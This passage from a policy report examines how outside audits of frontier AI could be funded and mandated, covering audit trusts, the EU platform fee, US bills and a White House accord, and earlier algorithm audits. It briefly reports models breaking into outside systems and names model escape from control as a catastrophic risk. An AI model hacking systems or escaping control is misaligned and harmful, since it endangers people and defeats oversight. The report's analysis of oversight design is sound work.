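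The hardest problem is probably that companies might gain influence over the fund's administrator instead of the auditor. The PCAOB collects its fee from many companies, but a few frontier developers would provide most of the money for an AI fund, and each could lobby for a smaller budget or friendlier committee members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that no industry money should go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and that companies should pay for shared testing tools instead. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what an audit needs but not vote on who gets the work. They also want yearly independent audits of the fund's accounts. Collecting the fee in advance and keeping a large reserve would let an audit continue while the company disputed its bill.

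## How would an audit trust funded by company profits work?

An audit trust would be a legally separate fund whose trustees use company money to pay for audits. Its main advantage is that a company couldn't take its money back after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues briefly suggest that the top frontier companies could pool money in a trust, but leave most of the design open, including who would appoint the trustees and how much each company would owe. They warn that a trust would depend on the companies' goodwill, and instead propose a compulsory fund with fees based on workload rather than profit.

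The closest working examples come from social media. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, and the EU charges large online platforms a fee capped at a share of their profits.

### The legal form

In a trust, a donor gives property to trustees, who must use it as the trust's founding document, the deed, requires. Most private trusts have beneficiaries, such as the donor's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. An audit trust would serve a purpose instead of beneficiaries. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, used a Delaware law to set up a purpose trust for the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that makes binding decisions about which posts can stay on the company's platforms. According to Business Law Today (2019), Delaware lets a donor divide the work among several trustees and change, or in some cases remove, their usual duties where the purpose requires it.

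Under the current deed (Oversight Board, 2025), the trust's purpose is to fund and oversee bodies that independently review content on "one or more online platforms", which is broad enough for it to work for companies other than Meta. An audit trust would need tighter wording, because trustees required only to "support AI safety" could spend everything on conferences and never commission an audit. But a deed that listed today's tests would soon be out of date.

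The Oversight Board's trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't cancel it and gives up its interest in whatever it pays in. The one exception is that, for tax reasons, Meta can demand any of the trust's assets in exchange for property of equal value. The trustees have to check the value, but the clause doesn't rule out payment in Meta's own shares. An audit trust should forbid payment in the company's shares, for the same reason that auditors shouldn't own shares in the companies they audit. If the purpose of the Oversight Board's trust becomes impossible, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together.

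Because there are no beneficiaries, the trustees owe their duty to the purpose. They are personally liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to it, and a court would need clear and convincing evidence of either. Under the same terms, a trustee of an audit trust who chose a weak auditor through poor judgement would not be personally liable. That protection helps attract good trustees, but someone still needs the right to hold trustees to the purpose. Delaware law allows for an "enforcer" to do this. An audit trust could name a state attorney general or a regulator, since people harmed by a bad audit would probably have no right to sue the trustees.

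### Who controls the Oversight Board's trust

The trust has three to six individual trustees, each paid $200,000 a year (the chair gets $220,000), with adjustments for inflation. A trust company holds the money and pays it out on their instructions. Meta gave up day-to-day control but kept several important powers:

| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing trustees | Meta | Chooses all of them, but can't choose a serving Board member |
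| Dismissing trustees | The other trustees at any time, or Meta at certain times | Needs no reason during those times |
| Investing the money | The trust company | Must approve the plan, as must the trustees |
| Ending a Board member's contract | The trustees | None |
| Changing the deed | The trustees | Must consent |
| Adding money | Meta | Can refuse |

A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign during the last six months of any term and the first 12 months of each later term. An amendment in December 2025 appears to have lengthened the period at the start of later terms from six months to 12. A trustee who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason not to annoy Meta for 18 of the 36 months in each later term.

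Board members have better protection because Meta takes no part in removing them. In a report on its public consultation, Facebook (2019) recorded worries that it would be able to remove members itself, and confirmed that this power would lie with the trust. A separate set of trustees must consent before a member's contract ends (Kalkar et al.), but this adds little protection because the same trustees manage the company that holds the contracts, and so approve their own decision. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for decisions about content. An audit trust could copy this rule and let trustees dismiss an auditor for misconduct but never for a finding.

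### How Meta's payments changed

Facebook initially committed $130 million for the Oversight Board's costs, such as offices, staff and travel, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). It later promised another $150 million, as the board announced in *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years.

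In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It also reported that staff expected another round of layoffs. Platformer relied on unnamed sources, but the Board's own announcement the next month fits their account. According to Reuters, the Board had secured $13 million to keep running through 2028. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024.

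None of this breaks the deed, which requires nobody to add money except to cover a shortfall in certain insurance premiums. The trustees can send Meta a financial report and recommend a payment, but Meta can ignore the recommendation. Making the trust irrevocable protected only the money already in it. That protection still helped the Board, which learned of a possible end to its funding more than two years ahead and has time to look for other work. According to Platformer, the trust could create a new body that serves other platforms.

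The Board also depends on Meta for part of its work. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. Users can also appeal to the Board directly, so Meta can't cut off all its work. An AI auditor would be in a weaker position, because if a developer refused to open its systems, even a well-funded trust could pay for little more than tests of the public product. Whatever requires companies to pay should therefore also require them to give auditors access.

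### The EU's supervisory fee

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal and harmful content online, has the European Commission supervise platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission recovers its costs through a yearly fee, which it works out in three steps:

1. It estimates what supervision will cost the following year.
2. It divides that amount among the services, with larger shares for those with more EU users.
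3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the preceding year, as the European Commission (2023) explains in the draft rules.

Profit therefore limits the fee but doesn't determine how the Commission initially divides the cost. The fee pays for the Commission's supervision, not for the outside audits that the same law requires.

A company that made a loss has a cap of zero. Before the first bills went out in 2023, Snapchat's owner confirmed that it would pay nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reported that X and Amazon would also owe almost nothing, while Google would owe €22 million. X arguably needed at least as much supervision as a profitable shopping site. Meta complained that companies with losses pay nothing, even if they have many users and create a lot of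 work for the regulator, and that others have to make up the difference, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta challenges supervisory fee for EU online content rules* (2024).

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both fee decisions for a reason unrelated to profits. Platforms counted their users in different ways, so the Commission had used a common method based on data from two outside firms. The judges accepted that it could use such a method, but held that it should have set the method out in a delegated act instead of attaching it to each company's bill. A delegated act is a type of EU rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

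The companies didn't get their money back straight away. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court found no error in the duty to pay. The judges also feared that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to afford its supervision, so they kept the bills in force until the Commission replaced them, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judges avoided the platforms' main complaints.

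Those complaints have continued. By the end of March 2026, both judgments were under appeal and six companies had a total of eleven cases pending, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Amazon, which had owed almost nothing in the first year, was one of the six. Yet every company paid its 2025 fee on time, and the Commission collected €54.8 million. Even companies that objected strongly enough to sue still paid, which is the clearest advantage of a compulsory charge over Meta's trust.

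The Commission also collected more than it needed. It had expected to spend €58.2 million on this work in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when estimating its 2027 costs. An audit trust could keep a surplus like this as a reserve.

### Splitting a $60 million budget

Suppose a trust needs $60 million a year to audit three developers. The figures below are invented for illustration. The last column shows the most each company would pay under a cap of 0.05% of profit, like the EU's.

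| Company | Revenue | Profit | Share by profit | Share by revenue | Most under a 0.05% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | Loss | $0 | $9.6 million | $0 |
| B | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1.9 million | $2.4 million | $0.5 million |
| C | $100 billion | $30 billion | $58.1 million | $48 million | $15 million |
| Total | $125 billion | | $60 million | $60 million | $15.5 million |

Company A may be making a loss because it spends everything it has on training the most capable model of the three. It probably needs the most thorough audit, but if the trust divides the cost in proportion to profit, A pays nothing and its competitors pay instead. Company C could fairly make the same complaint as Meta. It would also provide 97% of the trust's income, which would give it a lot of influence if it could threaten to stop paying.

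Capping each company's contribution at 0.05% of its profits would also leave the trust with only about a quarter of its $60 million budget. The EU can use such a low cap because it divides a similar amount among many more companies, some of them extremely profitable.

The trust's income and each company's bill also depend on whether the trust sets a percentage of profit or a total budget. Suppose the trust takes 0.19% of each company's profit, which raises about $60 million in the first year. Company C then spends another $15 billion on training and counts it all as a cost that year, which halves its profit. The trust's income falls to about $31 million just as C trains its largest model. If the trust instead sets a budget of $60 million and divides it among the companies in proportion to their profits, its income stays the same. But the fall in C's profit nearly doubles B's bill, from $1.9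 million to $3.75 million, even though B's own profit hasn't changed.

### Charging for something other than profit

A trust that split its costs among companies according to their revenue would at least charge company A. Revenue is also harder to hide than profit, because a company can't reduce it by raising its costs. But a developer could train a dangerous model and use it only internally for a year, without earning any revenue from it. A large company such as C might also earn most of its revenue from products unrelated to AI.

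Spending on computing power is probably a better base, since a developer can hardly train a frontier model without it. The proposed AI Assessment Fund would use a similar base, capital spending on general-purpose AI. However, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider may have little capital spending, so the trust should count rented computing power too. A company that found a much cheaper way to train its models would still pay less without being any safer.

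A minimum charge would deal with most of these cases. Each frontier developer could pay at least the expected cost of its own audit, whether or not it made a profit, and the trust could divide its shared costs among developers according to how much each spends on computing power. Profit might still be used to decide which small developers get a discount. The trust would no longer be strictly funded by profits, but company A would pay for its own audit.

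### Moving or delaying profits

If a legislature still preferred to use profit, it would have to decide whose profit counts. At a hearing in June 2025, Meta's lawyer argued that the Commission should have looked at the subsidiary it regulates, not the whole group, according to Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok challenge supervisory fee in major EU court*. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the more recent court cases also challenge the use of group-wide profits.

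Contributions to the trust would be easy to avoid if they were based only on the AI subsidiary's profit. The parent company could charge the subsidiary a high price for chips, data or the use of a brand name until no profit remained. Using group accounts prevents this, because payments within a group cancel out, although Meta has a point that the EU regulates particular services and not everything the group does. A company could also delay its profits, even under group accounts, for example by bringing forward costs. Averaging profits over three to five years would make such delays less useful, but a company that invested heavily for a decade could still pay very little.

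Companies will probably sue over any formula that costs them millions. The EU had early warning of this when the Commission consulted on its draft rules for supervisory fees. The use of profit, including group profit, was a recurring topic in the 11 responses, according to the European Parliament's *Detailed methodologies and procedures regarding the supervisory fees charged by the Commission*. A law that set up an audit trust should therefore contain the formula itself or specify who can set it and how. It should also require companies to pay while they sue and let the trust keep working until a court settles the dispute.

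### Trustees close to the donors

An audit trust would fail at its main job if developers appointed the trustees and the trustees then chose lenient auditors. One possible solution is in Meta's deed, which lets Meta give up any of its powers permanently or assign them to someone else, though Meta hasn't had to do either. AI developers could do this on the day they set up a trust, for example by giving the power to appoint trustees to a panel of judges, universities and consumer groups. Each trustee could serve one long term, so that none would be hoping for reappointment, and only a court could dismiss a trustee early, for serious misconduct.

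The rules on conflicts of interest would also have to cover the whole AI industry. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists the chair of its trust, Stephen Neal, as a member of Nvidia's board. That is no obvious problem for a trust concerned with Facebook posts, but it would be a serious conflict in an AI audit trust because Nvidia sells chips to many of the developers under audit. Each of Meta's trustees must declare every year that they have no disqualifying conflicts, but the other trustees can waive most of these if Meta agrees. Donors to an audit trust should have no say in such waivers.

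### Replacing voluntary top-ups

A law requiring developers to pay is the surest way to avoid what happened to the Oversight Board. Until one exists, developers could sign contracts to pay a fixed amount for, say, five years, and the trustees could sue any developer that stopped paying. The contracts would bind only the developers that signed them, and the trustees would have to ask for more money when they ended.

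A reserve would keep audits going if payments stopped, as in the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The EU collects its fee the year before it spends the money. A trust could do the same and also hold two years' costs in reserve, which is $120 million in the example above. The trustees would need a rule for refilling the reserve.

Companies could also give the trust enough money at the start for its investment returns to fund the audits. If the trust could safely spend 4% of its money each year, it would need $1.5 billion to pay for $60 million of audits a year. That is 5% of company C's profit for one year, so the largest developers could afford it, but they would give up any future influence over the trust. The trust would have to invest outside the AI industry, or a crash in AI shares could wipe out much of its money.

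Even if a law requires AI developers to fund audits, it may be worth putting the money in a trust instead of an agency's budget. An agency's budget can shrink from one year to the next, as the US accounting board's did. A government could still lower the charge on developers, but taking back money that already belonged to the trust would be harder.

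## Which laws and agreements call for outside audits of frontier AI?

A compulsory levy or trust for audits would need a law, but so far few laws require frontier developers to have an outside audit. Illinois has passed one that requires audits from 2028. Members of the US Congress have proposed a stricter federal law, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily.

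| Rule or agreement | Legal force | Who is covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Outside assessors | A state agency designates assessors, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors | None required, but anyone who audits AI must register |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
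| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Large frontier developers | A yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest companies |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | An external auditor or evaluator, hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Following a framework and having a good one

Most of the US rules rely on a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to delay any model that answers more than 60% of the test questions correctly. A compliance audit checks whether the developer kept that promise. An adequacy assessment examines whether 60% is a safe limit and whether the questions cover the steps that attackers find hardest. If a model that scores 50% can already help an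 attacker, the developer could pass every compliance audit and still release that model.

Compliance is much easier to judge because the criteria are in writing and most of the evidence is in the company's records. Two competent auditors should usually agree. But a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. It could replace the 60% limit with a promise to "take the score into account", which is almost impossible to break. Lawmakers can discourage this by setting minimum contents for frameworks, or by having an outsider judge whether the framework is good enough.

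### What the states have done

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and each year to update it and have an independent audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, which offered input on the wording, the law also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a separate report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

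California started by regulating auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside assessors. The agency can then designate IVOs. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

California could therefore end up with approved assessors who have few clients, unless insurers, customers or another state's law creates demand for their work. Illinois's audit requirement might do so, since the developers it covers will need qualified auditors by 2028. If California defines an audit broadly, the registration rule's ban might also apply to journalists and academics who test a system without the company's permission. Limiting the definition to auditors hired by a client would avoid this.

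Connecticut and Virginia are moving more slowly. Connecticut is trying a pilot, and Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. Companies can voluntarily sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they meet those duties. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to the company's own tests, and to give them adequate access, information and time.

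The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. One is when the model is similarly safe to one the company has already assessed. The other is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one, though it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but a company that doesn't want an evaluator has little reason to search hard.

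The company also chooses its evaluators, who test the model but don't necessarily judge how the company is run. The code therefore requires an outside evaluation rather than a full audit, as those terms are used for audits elsewhere. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of such models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act itself.

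### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require compliance audits for large developers and adequacy assessments for the largest. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still there in early September.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models are placed in the upper tiers based on their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules.

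| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Large" developers: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | "Very large" developers: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Main question | Has the company substantially followed its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and fixes keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
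| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed, with nothing redacted | The same |
| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company, from organisations that the Under Secretary has licensed |
| Who pays | The company, but never according to the result | The company, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |
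| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Start | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first licensed organisation has room for a client |

Very large developers need both. Newly qualifying companies get at least 90 days to arrange either one. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a licence, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay the adequacy assessments indefinitely.

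The public report must state what kind of information the company redacted and why. For the assessments, federal and participating state officials can challenge a redaction they consider too broad, and the Under Secretary then decides. METR could not appeal Anthropic's redactions in this way.

The bill's access rules would also have helped Apollo, because OpenAI would have risked a fine by narrowing a review. Companies can still insist that auditors read documents on site and take no notes, and they may dispute what is "reasonably necessary". A year of daily fines for one violation would total $365 million, about 11% of the yearly AI spending of the smallest company in the top tier.

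### How the continuing assessment would work

The assessor, a licensed IVO, would examine the risks of a company's internal use of its models as well as the risks of releasing them. Each report would then go through four steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
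3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether another team gets the same results, much as the re-checks in Gujarat did.

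An IVO must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for an initial period of up to 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

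The trigger for a referral is unclear, though. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a risk can be present for years without causing harm. An IVO that read the definition literally might refer nearly every serious weakness. If it wanted to keep its client, it might instead wait for signs that a disaster was close.

A company could also ignore an ordinary recommendation without an automatic fine, because the bill contains no general duty to carry out the IVO's fixes. The Under Secretary's rules might add one. The bill does penalise companies that refuse access, miss a report or mislead the Under Secretary. As the bill stands, a company could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking a strict framework, but not for following a weak one that met the minimum requirements.

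### What counts as acceptable

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An audit under the bill would therefore not cover a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of women.

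A company's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits but could cause $10 trillion of harm. If the chance of that harm is 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3% it is $300 billion and the model fails. An IVO has no test that can determine whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 1% or 3%. It would also have to estimate the benefits, which takes different skills from finding a model's hidden abilities.

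The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh benefits for a company's customers against risks to people who never use its models. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a company could hire the more lenient one.

Each independent verification organisation (IVO) would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to judge the plan adequate before granting one. This would let methods improve without a new law, but companies could also compare the approved plans and choose the least demanding, much as issuers of debt shopped for credit ratings. The Under Secretary could narrow the differences between plans by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

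The Under Secretary must consider more efficient training methods when reviewing the computing threshold, but can only raise it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, new companies could stay outside the law.

### Would the assessors be independent?

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources, but the companies it assessed would then pay its fees. The bill bans compliance auditors from taking fees that depend on the audit's result, and leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Companies would choose their own auditors of both kinds and would not have to rotate them.

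The bill does give IVOs a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. The threat of losing a licence partly replaces the pay for accuracy in the Gujarat experiment, but it works only if someone later discovers the mistake. It may also encourage IVOs to recommend every possible fix, so that one of them covers whatever goes wrong.

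Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A small nonprofit would probably not risk assessing a frontier model without some protection from lawsuits. But this protection goes much further than covering honest mistakes, because it would also shield an IVO that had been grossly careless.

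The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they have enough capacity and how independent they are. Congress would learn from these reports if the market came to consist of a few firms that depend on a few clients for their income, but it would have to pass another law to change who chooses and pays the IVOs.

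### Overriding the states

The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of those risks, or report incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection and civil rights. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists three frontier safety laws, Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among those the bill is meant to override.

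Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, and their auditors could spend more time on models and less on paperwork. But the override would take effect as soon as the bill became law. If that happened in late 2027, for instance, Illinois could lose its audits just before they began, and the first federal audits would not be due until late 2028. Delaying the override until the federal audits start would close this gap.

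California's new laws might survive, since AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 does not require developers to hire anyone. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord followed several incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding".

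The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external assessor only has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is a question of compliance, so a company with weak controls could get a good report as long as they worked the way it had designed them. The company could also hire an evaluator to run tests instead of an auditor to reach a conclusion.

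Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord also doesn't guarantee any particular access, require a public report or set a penalty.

In early December, the companies agreed to the first deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

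| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The companies are thus due to hire their auditors a month before they are due to finish the standards the auditors will presumably apply. An auditor could advise on the standards during that month, but it would then be applying standards it had advised on. SpaceX signed up to the deadlines as the owner of xAI. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

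Opinions of the accord depend partly on what people expect to follow it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as a case of companies accepting responsibility. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

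### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for a mandate is that companies can withdraw from voluntary audits or limit them when they expect bad results. Companies that voluntarily host evaluators also create records that a court could demand, which puts them at a legal disadvantage to competitors that don't. A mandate would remove this disadvantage because competitors' audits would create such records too.

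In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

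That criticism usually means that a big company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. The worry is reasonable for any expensive audit, but it applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which would exempt a company from both kinds of review if it had spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years. The bigger danger under the Act is that the assessors come to depend on their clients, or that the Under Secretary, a political appointee, licenses only organisations the administration likes.

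Others would rather leave audits to the companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary audits can start sooner, and companies can change them as they learn what works, but the embedded assessments at OpenAI show that a company can also change them in its own favour.

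The lack of settled standards is a harder objection to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build, and that experts disagree about the main risks. The Transparency Coalition says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. A law that required auditors to declare a model safe could force them to claim more than they know, and a government licence would lead people to trust that claim more than they should.

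This objection is much stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits. An auditor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, so lawmakers could require compliance audits now. They could also introduce adequacy assessments in stages. In the first years, assessors could list the weaknesses they found and explain their reasoning, without having to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

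## What changed after deployed algorithms were audited?

Compulsory audits of frontier models have barely begun, but New York City and the EU have required audits of more ordinary algorithms since 2023. The clearest recorded improvement followed a 2018 audit that no law required and no company requested.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades (2018) tested three commercial products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers had only black-box access. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin type, and counted every product's mistakes in each group. Most earlier test sets contained far more lighter-skinned faces, so a product could score well overall while often failing on darker-skinned women.

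All three products had this fault. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported a second test, run in August 2018 on the same photographs as the first audit. It added products from Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had already released new versions, within seven months of that audit.

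| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Amazon, which had not received the bad publicity, was still making almost as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the worst products in the first audit. This is roughly what one would expect if bad publicity pushed companies to fix their products.

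But the comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the difference. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, so they may have improved too. If Amazon's error rate had started at 60%, it would have fallen almost as far as Megvii's. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and large companies with big research teams might have improved faster anyway. The comparison covers only five companies, and IBM ended up not far ahead of Kairos. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its product to formal portraits of politicians without improving it as much on other pictures. Testing with a new set of faces would have ruled this out.

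Better accuracy also left several harms unaddressed. A product that classifies sex more accurately still sorts everyone into two categories, including people who fit neither. The audit didn't test how well software matches a face to a name, which is how police use it, and a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest. More accurate matching would also make it easier to track people who don't want to be tracked.

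### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool.

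The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group.

If the tool selects applicants, the rate is the share of a group that it selects. If it scores them, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the sample's median score.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, however, and a ratio below 0.8 may lead to a lawsuit.

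Using the median can also hide disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The required calculation gives an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of those are men, women get interviews at 43% of the men's rate, which the calculation doesn't show.

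The audit doesn't cover age, disability or religion, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Many tools fall outside the law. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one needs an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that vendors had lobbied the city for narrower definitions. Civil society groups warned that employers would use this definition to declare themselves exempt.

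### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and the researchers who organised the search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

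These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

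One company said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. This change may not have helped applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too and no law makes employers publish figures on them.

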